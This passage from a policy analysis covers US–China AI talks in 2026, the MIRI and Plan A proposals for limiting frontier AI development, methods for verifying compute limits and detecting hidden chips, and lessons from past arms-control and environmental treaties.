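The understanding on military AI is almost as vague. In an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions", then only major operations. The second version would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had launched the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding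 will work.

Even so, it goes further than the two countries' position in February, when both declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain. It is also broader than the Biden–Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in 2024 both governments published the same commitment, whereas this one is known from Bessent's statement and does not appear in the account by 杨 and 王.

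According to 杨 and 王, the leaders agreed to write an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability. This agreement could become more important if the plan includes AI, because the two governments would then have a place to define the guardrails in writing.

The US continued to put pressure on Chinese AI during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The meeting still went ahead, so the two governments can apparently discuss AI risk during a dispute over chips.

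### APEC and the G20

China hosted the November summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Asia-Pacific economies, and wanted AI regulation to be one of the main themes. On AI, the leaders' final text only praised APEC's efforts to "advance discussions", according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). APEC cannot make binding decisions, and its members could not agree even on strong wording.

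APEC's leaders also adopted a separate statement on technology. El Balad (2026) reported in *أبيك" يشدد على الاستخدام الآمن والموثوق للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم النمو الشامل* that before the summit China had proposed a statement on the digital economy and AI that would address the risks of unsafe development. The adopted statement's title, given in Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), refers to "emerging technologies" rather than AI. This suggests that other members weakened the proposal, though the title is limited evidence of the statement's contents.

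G20 leaders will meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year.

The G20 summit is unlikely to produce limits on AI. A White House official said in September that the US would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The US, as host, has made AI innovation and deregulation two of the summit's three main themes (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). This agenda is nearly the opposite of the G20's role after the financial crisis, so any progress is more likely to come from a private conversation between Trump and Xi.

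### Ceiling or first step

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to give up the chance to win. He still sees some value in dialogue because it could help each government understand the risks and build confidence between them.

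The more hopeful view, which GCSP holds, is that limited coordination makes stronger coordination more likely. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough in November either, but she thinks even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for future cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University likewise recommends starting with how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. The usual precedent is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests less than two months later.

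But the hotline didn't necessarily cause the treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis had pushed the two governments towards both. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but no arms control treaty has followed. A link is also useful in a crisis only if both sides are willing to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

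On McGuire's reading, 2027 would bring more meetings but few new obligations. The incident channel might start working, since it requires little of either country, but the "joint guardrails" would stay undefined or repeat what both countries already do. Disputes over chips would continue because each side would still be trying to win.

If September was a first step, the two governments will probably start working out the details in 2027 by agreeing on what counts as an incident, exchanging methods for testing models before release, and putting at least some of the guardrails in writing. A first step would not imply a cap on training that year. The first Soviet–American limits on nuclear missiles came nine years after the hotline. At the same pace, limits on AI would arrive in 2035, later than the AI Futures Project's typical date for superintelligence.

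McGuire's reading would be less plausible if either government used the channel to report an embarrassing incident of its own, or if the action plan required companies to test their models. It would be more plausible if the AI talks stopped because of a dispute over chips or Taiwan. Another summit wouldn't help much in choosing between the two readings, because we would expect one under either.

So far the evidence fits McGuire's reading slightly better. November brought new promises about guardrails and military AI, but no binding written commitments from either side. Two months is too short to rule out the more hopeful view, though, and the leaders have met often enough to quickly put a spoken promise in writing if they want to.

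## What an agreement would restrict and whether cheating could be detected

None of the promises the United States and China made to each other in 2026 requires inspections of data centres, but a limit on training would be hard to verify without them, because a forbidden training run looks much like permitted work from outside the building. Anyone who proposes a limit therefore has to explain what it would forbid and how each side would detect cheating by the other.

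Two groups have proposed agreements in enough detail to test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement in November 2025 that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from July 2026, would let companies keep improving AI under joint American and Chinese control and delay superintelligence until 2040.

### MIRI's draft

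*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the United States and China the leading role. They would form an Executive Council to govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Other countries could join, and those that stayed out would lose access to AI chips.

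The draft would make training above 10²⁴ FLOP illegal. Developers would need approval and supervision for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely. The ban would start at a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in several national rules. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than too low.

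To enforce those thresholds, the coalition would gather the world's AI chips into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies as well as the large developers.

The draft would also ban some research, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without extra compute. The ban would cover work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Training runs under supervision could use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues would exempt AI for specific uses, such as self-driving cars.

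Enforcement against outsiders would start with export controls on chips and the machines that make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could move from diplomacy and sanctions to "Protective Actions" that disrupt the project. That wording doesn't rule out force, but the draft includes a dispute process meant to make Protective Actions rare.

The restrictions would last until researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist, so they propose a staged version that begins with transparency measures.

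### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. It tells a year-by-year story in which an American president proposes a deal and China accepts. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would first order the few firms that design or make AI chips to supply new ones only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. They would also trace the chips already in use and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which each side could audit on the other's territory.

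Existing companies would keep training and selling models that stayed under a ceiling on capability. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. In the story, the ceiling rises quickly in the early 2030s and stops in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. Those AIs then spend several years working on alignment.

Plan A takes the opposite approach to research from MIRI's draft. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that companies should publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could see what the others were doing. To limit how much this openness helps cheats, governments would steer companies towards improving their models with more compute instead of better algorithms. A reply in the discussion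 of *Additional Research for Plan A* explains that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects.

More compute would also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Kokotajlo warns that the race could then resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before, and so go much faster. Plan A therefore proposes that if the deal broke down, the data centres built since it began would be destroyed. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critique, explains that each side's newest computers would be on territory the other could reach. This might deter a government from walking out, but only if it believed that its rival would destroy extremely valuable property during a crisis.

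*Additional Research for Plan A* cites a critic, Tom Davidson, who calls the extra compute "dry tinder". The paper suggests a version of the plan that would mainly limit compute instead of algorithms, which it describes as easier to enforce. This version would be closer to MIRI's draft.

### From declared sites to hidden ones

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. It might cover claims about, for example, the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied and the uses of a finished model.

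Scher and Thiergart (2024) assess how feasible the main verification methods are in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume "substantial political will", meaning committed support from key decision-makers, and a cheater with the resources of a state. Under those assumptions, they think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice. But the great majority of the methods need years of research first, and until then inspectors would need more physical access to make up for the missing technology. The table combines these assessments with the methods in the two proposals.

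| Step | What it would establish | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare sites | Where the data centres are and how many chips they hold | Company records and satellite images | A duty to report to the other government |
| Account for chips | Whether every chip sold is at a declared site | Sales records | Foreign auditors in factories, and chips that can prove where they are |
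| Inspect | Whether the declared chips are there and stay there | Visits, counts and cameras | Permission to enter |
| Check use | Whether chips are training a model, and how large the run is | Slower data links, with minor changes | Tamper-proof monitors, and a data centre that both sides trust |
| Find hidden projects | Whether chips, electricity or researchers are unaccounted for | Intelligence agencies, satellites and whistleblowers | Agreed rights to inspect suspicious sites and interview researchers |

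Declaring sites is the easiest step. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The other side could partly check the declarations with satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends these as one independent method among several. The images can show a building's size, but not how many chips are inside.

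Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips themselves. Inspectors could immediately begin counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Later, chips might report their location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. The reply time shows roughly how far away a chip is, since no signal travels faster than light. The weak point is the secret key that each chip uses to identify itself, because someone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

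### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors also need to know what the chips at a declared site are doing. One approach is to log the work of every chip, check the log, and show that too little time is left for a forbidden training run. How well this works depends on the threshold.

Epoch AI's *How Big Could an AI Manhattan Project Get* calculates that 27 million H100 equivalents working for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would use about 2.5% of a year's chip time for a 10²⁶ FLOP run and 0.025% for a 10²⁴ FLOP run. If logs accounted for 99% of the chips' time, the remaining 1% would be too little for the larger run but enough for the smaller one. Epoch AI's other estimate for the same project is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so real chips may be two or three times slower, but the conclusion would be the same. MIRI's low threshold therefore makes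 the agreement much harder to verify in this way.

Inspectors could check the logs by repeating a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They would have to do this in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Slower data links look more practical. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors could check these links without seeing any code. At Epoch AI's rate, 128 H100s would take 19 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP but only about 70 days to perform 10²⁴, so enforcing MIRI's threshold would require another check inside each group.

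A more thorough solution is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor beside the AI chip that can record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. A sealed enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips.

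In July 2026, *Introducing Plan A* still put the monitoring technology it needs one to two years away. The devices may not be identical, but they are evidently not much closer to being ready. Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

Plan A's ceiling also requires tests of what a model can do. Some chips can already run an approved test without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current versions of these chips could withstand an attack by a state. They also warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so even a perfectly secure test might miss a dangerous ability. Compute thresholds are cruder than capability ceilings, but inspectors know what they are measuring.

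### What the missing 1.5% could do

*Introducing Plan A* reports that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Governments could trace chips outside these data centres through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* gives a more precise estimate. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. So 1.5% is close to a bad case under these assumptions, but it would be too low if China prepared for longer or the American search was poor.

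Epoch AI's *Chip Smuggling* equates 660,000 H100s with roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. A hidden 1.5% of that stock would be 330,000 chips. At the rate used above, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 minutes, 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days, and nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Even if the real speed were a third of this, inspectors couldn't hope to catch such a run in progress and would have to find the chips beforehand.

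Plan A accepts that a hidden project could train large models but argues that it would still be too slow to matter. A reply on the plan's behalf in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal, and roughly a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a hidden AI would need more than ten years to improve itself enough to give its owner a decisive advantage.

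That result depends on several assumptions:

- The project can't get many more chips, because both governments audit the factories.
- It can't secretly use the best legal AIs for its research, because monitors watch how people use them.
- Better algorithms don't make up for its shortage of compute.
- The deal starts early enough, about a year before AI can automate coding in the scenario. *Additional Research for Plan A* includes a warning that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal started later.

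The assumption about algorithms probably matters most. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued and the hidden project benefited fully, it would overcome a 30-fold shortage of compute in about three years (ln 30 ÷ ln 3 = 3.1), reaching the level the leading labs were at when the deal began. For that to take ten years, the improvement would have to slow to about 1.4 times a year. This calculation is far cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows why Plan A has to restrain algorithmic progress as well as find chips.

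According to *Additional Research for Plan A*, members of the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### How well outsiders can count chips

Current estimates of how many chips China has are much less precise than Plan A requires. Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone differ by about 6% of the world's stock, four times the share that Plan A expects to lose track of.

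ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate studies of China's total compute. One counted supplies, and the other worked out how many chips Chinese models would need. Both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents, despite large uncertainties. But Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a total of about two million. The two totals may refer to different dates, but they differ by more than twice the 330,000 chips that would make up 1.5% of the world's stock.

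These researchers lacked the access to data centres that an agreement would provide. Many smuggled chips may also be in large data centres that Beijing could declare. To hide 330,000 of its 2.8 million chips, China would have to leave about one in eight undeclared, and many people would have to keep the secret. However, Beijing is best placed to find the smuggled chips and might also want to hide them.

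Sales records are not reliable enough to settle the question. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes how Huawei used shell companies to buy from TSMC more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites interviews with eight smuggling networks and evidence that each had made deals worth over $100 million. It also describes smugglers deceiving inspectors who had announced their visit.

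Both proposals partly address this problem. Plan A would put auditors from both countries in the factories, so a false customer would have to fool two governments as well as the manufacturer. MIRI's draft would use challenge inspections, in which one side demands access to a suspicious site. These measures would work better for future chips than for the millions companies have already sold.

Scher and colleagues think it would not be enough to monitor new chips and wait for the old ones to become obsolete, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 330,000 hidden chips are enough for a dangerous project, they remain enough however many monitored chips the world adds.

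### When less compute is enough

A compute threshold also weakens with time. If the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling threefold each year, it will eventually be possible to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today on the small clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. The last column uses Epoch AI's rate and does not account for practical limits such as memory.

| Years after signing | Compute needed for the same capability (FLOP) | Training time on 16 H100s |
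|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 154 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 17 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 23 months |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 11 weeks |

After a little over four years, such a model would fall below the threshold at which MIRI's proposal bans training. After about eight years, developers could train it without permission. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

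This is their main reason for restricting research. If the restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.3 times a year, the model would fall below the ban's threshold in about 18 years instead of four. Small clusters might also gain less than the table suggests, since some improvements may help mainly in very large training runs.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would no longer help. The AI Futures Project replies in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that leaps that work with very little compute seem to be rare. People have long thought about AI designs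 modelled on the brain, for example, without succeeding. That is reasonable evidence for the next few years, but weaker for an agreement meant to last for decades.

Developers can also split training across many smaller data centres, which Scher and Thiergart expect to become easier as distributed training methods improve. They mention sites of 5,000 chips, and housing 330,000 chips would take 66 of these. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a single site with all 330,000 would draw nearly half a gigawatt, which is hard to hide. Each of the 66 smaller sites would draw about seven megawatts, which could be mistaken for ordinary industrial use.

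A cheat who spreads chips across many sites needs more staff and equipment, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more chances to expose the cheating. Data also travels more slowly between sites than within one. Still, inspectors couldn't safely ignore small data centres, and slowing the links at declared sites wouldn't affect undeclared ones. This is another reason to track chips instead of looking for large buildings.

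### Research that leaves no trace

Researchers can devise better algorithms without using monitored chips, so MIRI's draft relies on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Governments would gather intelligence, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check supervised training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done restricted research.

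If a large, organised programme operated for long, these measures would probably cause rumours of it to surface, but they are much less likely to catch a few trusted people working in secret. Proponents can reply that a new idea is worth little until someone tests it on a large model, which would take chips. This reply is strongest in the first years of an agreement, before thresholds become less effective, and it weakens as the test needs fewer chips.

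Plan A is instead meant to remove the motive by requiring companies to publish their methods, so that they gain less by finding better ones. But a government with a secret project would still benefit, because it could read the published research without sharing its own. In the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*, one reader asks what would stop such a project from recreating the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to develop. Plan A's main protection is the project's shortage of compute, which depends on how many chips it could hide.

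Publishing everything would also be hard to impose. *Total Research Transparency Would Be Nice*, by a member of METR's staff, calls it a "very tall order" because powerful companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. According to the post, the likely outcome is a more limited system in which outside auditors see what the public can't. METR is already developing ways to do this, including placing auditors inside AI companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept. American auditors in American companies would provide useful practice, but admitting auditors who answer to a rival government would be a much bigger step.

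### Inspectors and state secrets

Wilkinson and colleagues expect China to refuse intrusive inspections. The United States would probably object too, especially to inspections of chips used for military or intelligence work. Either government might ask to exempt its most secret data centres, but these would be ideal places to hide a forbidden training run.

Proponents reply that inspectors can count chips without learning what the chips compute, and check data links without reading any code. A chip that reports its location only has to reveal the general area. A FlexHEG could confirm that a chip was doing its declared work while keeping the details secret. Both sides would have to trust the device, though, and Chinese officials might suspect an American-designed one of spying. They would probably want to help design it and to inspect samples themselves.

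Even with good instruments, people would have to make some judgements. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* gives the example of an anomaly in the compute records that could be an accounting error or a sign of a hidden project. Such ambiguous cases would be common under MIRI's threshold, because a forbidden run could fit into 0.025% of a large site's annual computing. Governments would have to judge each case, since treating every discrepancy as cheating would soon wreck the agreement and always accepting the innocent explanation would make cheating easy.

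The methods that protect secrets best are the least ready, so an agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely on visits, counts and cameras, probably with inspectors present for long periods. Waiting for better devices would make inspection more acceptable, but it would also give developers time to find more efficient algorithms and companies time to sell more untracked chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether the parties can verify it. If so, governments have a reason to pay for the devices before they agree on any limits. Either country could start this work without the other's permission and test the devices in its own data centres first.

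## What earlier treaties show about compliance and survival

A government can keep violating a treaty after it is caught, and one that has kept every rule can still withdraw. Earlier treaties give some idea of how often each of these happens. Their overall record is poor, but the treaties between Washington and Moscow, which are the closest parallel to a US–China deal, did better than most.

### The broad record

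*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic attempt to measure whether treaties achieve their aims. The team reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effects statistically, as Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They pooled results from the 82 better studies. Because these measured very different outcomes, they first converted each result to a Z-statistic, which expresses an effect relative to its statistical uncertainty.

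The team compared six policy fields, and only trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman give the example of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associate with more child labour. One possible reason is that repressive governments sign for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences afterwards.

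Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published protocol, shows that the team planned from the start to compare policy fields and enforcement mechanisms, so these findings are less likely to be chance results picked out afterwards.

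The finding on oversight is awkward for AI proposals that depend on inspection, but in a deal between two rivals, inspection makes a serious penalty possible. A critical report on a country's human rights usually does that country little harm, whereas an inspector who found a secret training run would give the other side a reason to resume racing.

The review also covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it excludes the US–Russian arms treaties and would exclude a direct deal between Washington and Beijing. Its results concern 53 treaties, although *Lessons for COP30* describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly how many exist. Poirier and Hoffman say that some of the treaties without a measurable effect may have had too little rigorous study. They also report that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have less effect, which is mildly encouraging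 for a deal between two countries.

Researchers found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. Poirier suggests in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* that the negotiations may matter more than enforcement years later. Another possible explanation is that governments sign treaties that require what they had already decided to do. Political scientists call this screening, and *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them.

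Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of the review. Specialists in environmental treaties have studied related questions and reached mixed conclusions. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, drew on 147 articles to identify conditions for success, including attention to implementation and credible leadership. Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, by contrast, see many meetings and decisions but very little effect on the world, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

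### Five agreements

Individual cases say more about why agreements hold or fail.

| Agreement | Key parties | Cost of compliance | Detecting cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | The main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals | Low once substitutes existed | Easy: the gases show up in air samples | 98% of the substances phased out, no withdrawals |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five nuclear powers and about 40 countries able to build a bomb | Low for most, high for states with dangerous neighbours | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | Four nuclear-armed states outside it, one of which withdrew |
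| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | The US and the Soviet Union | Low for the US, which had already given up these weapons | Very hard | A large secret Soviet programme |
| Strategic arms treaties (1972–2026) | The US and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Moderate: each kept enough weapons to destroy the other | Fairly easy | Limits mostly held, then lapsed |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran, the US and five other powers | High for Iran, low for the others | Good at declared sites | The US left in 2018 |

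Advocates of an AI agreement would most like to repeat the success of the Montreal Protocol. A few firms made most of the chemicals it restricted, just as a few firms make most AI chips. Members also stopped trading those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, much as MIRI's draft would deny chips to countries that stay out. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, while a company forbidden to train a frontier model has nothing comparable to sell.

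Cheating on the Montreal Protocol was also unusually easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Beijing tightened enforcement. Foreign scientists could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it releases no telltale gas for them to measure.

### Counting missiles

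The strategic arms treaties are politically closer to an AI deal, because two rivals limited weapons that each considered vital and checked each other's compliance. New START, the last of these treaties, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

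On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped the data exchanges. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both countries still said they were observing the numerical limits. President Trump claimed that the treaty was being "grossly violated", but WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Washington accused Russia of violations over inspections, never of exceeding the limits.

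New START's limits apparently survived nearly six years without inspections and three without data exchanges, despite a war in Europe. WHEE also cites Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, as saying that American intelligence can judge Russian compliance without Russian help. AI limits probably wouldn't survive under similar conditions, because chips are harder to count from outside than missile silos and submarines, and the calculations that chips perform are much harder to count. Extra warheads also add little for a country that can already destroy its enemy, whereas extra compute might decide who leads in AI.

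New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, and Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. His administration wanted a better treaty that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue.

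The treaty's end matters for AI because a third country had made a two-party deal look inadequate. No third country is close to the AI frontier now, but one might be in ten years. China's refusal to join nuclear talks may be even more relevant. Its foreign ministry said that asking China to take part was "neither fair nor reasonable" while its arsenal was so much smaller than America's. Beijing could say the same about an AI agreement that froze the American lead.

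### Inspectors and presidents

Like AI, nuclear technology has both peaceful and dangerous uses and depends on equipment that few suppliers make. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check that members aren't diverting civilian material to weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 190 parties to the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

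Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The inspectors learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and governments then negotiated wider inspection powers. Undeclared data centres would pose the same problem for an AI deal. But limits on frontier AI would fall mainly on the leaders, whereas under the treaty most members give up weapons they don't have and the five leading powers keep theirs for now.

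The Iran deal failed even though inspections worked. In return for sanctions relief, Iran restricted its uranium enrichment and admitted inspectors, who repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. Trump pulled out in May 2018, 28 months after the deal took effect, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. *Introducing Plan A* uses this case to argue that a slow AI deal might collapse before it achieved anything.

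The Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved, so one president could drop what another had agreed to. An AI agreement might begin the same way. If Trump signed one in mid-2027, a new president would take office about 18 months later. But a president would have more to lose by leaving an AI agreement, because China might hope to overtake the United States in AI, while Iran couldn't have overtaken it in nuclear weapons.

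### A large secret programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. It bans a class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the first detailed account from inside the programme came from a scientist who defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

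Rumours spread about the Soviet programme, but the Soviet government was able to deny them for more than a decade. This weakens the argument that too many people would know about a big AI project for it to stay hidden. An AI agreement that relied on whistleblowers to expose banned research could face the same problem.

Unlike a secret biological weapons project, a secret AI project needs a great many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can try to trace. Both of the detailed AI proposals include inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention began without them, and talks among its members to add them failed in 2001. Even now, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the convention as a sound legal basis for screening orders of synthetic DNA but predicts that new obligations will be hard to agree on. This is a reason to doubt the plan of signing a weak AI agreement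 first and strengthening it later.

### Two success rates

These cases allow a rough estimate of how likely an AI deal is to last. An agreement counts as a success here if, for ten years after it takes effect, its main parties stay in and nobody is known to have broken its central limits on a large scale. Ten years is about the minimum that Plan A would need.

One reasonable reference class is treaties between Washington and Moscow that limited nuclear missiles, or defences against them, and were meant to last at least ten years. Four of these took effect. Another reasonable class is prominent agreements to prevent work on weapons of mass destruction at sites that also have peaceful uses. AI poses a similar problem because the same data centre can do both permitted and forbidden work.

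| Reference class | Lasted ten years | Failed | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaties between Washington and Moscow | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, INF Treaty, START, New START | None | 100% | 83% |
| Controls on technology with peaceful uses | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention, the 1994 US–North Korea deal, Iran deal | 40% | 43% |

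The adjusted rate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each class, a standard correction for small samples. Without it, four successes out of four would imply that failure was impossible. For the missile treaties the calculation is (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), and for the other class it is (2 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2).

So the choice of class changes the estimate by roughly a factor of two. The earlier calculation, with a four-year window and a 50% chance of alarm, gave a 10% chance that the two countries would sign an agreement. The chance that they would sign one and keep it for ten years is then about 8% using the first class and 4% using the second. This ignores any delay before the agreement takes effect.

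Both lists involve judgement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty counts as a success even though the Soviet Union later admitted that one of its radars violated it. Adding the 1991 agreement under which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear sites would raise the second class's success rate from 43% to 50%. Shortening the test to five years would instead raise it to 57%, because the North Korean deal froze the country's plutonium production for eight years.

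Screening isn't a problem for this calculation, which estimates how long a signed agreement would last, because governments would choose whether to sign an AI agreement just as they did with earlier treaties. But a frightened government might sign an agreement it would normally have refused, and then regret it when the fear passed.

A cap on chips at large declared sites is most like the missile treaties, while a ban on research, or on training at hidden sites, is more like the second class. An agreement signed before the monitoring devices are ready would therefore probably warrant an estimate nearer 43%. Even that may be too high, because better algorithms would keep weakening a fixed limit on training compute, whereas a limit of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2026 as in 2011.

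### How agreements end

Unlike limits on warheads, limits on AI also need a way to end. Most people lose nothing if a cap on warheads lasts forever, but a permanent cap on AI would mean giving up whatever good a safe version could do. Finke surveyed comparable treaties and found that none specifies when its goal has been achieved and the restrictions can stop. They mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

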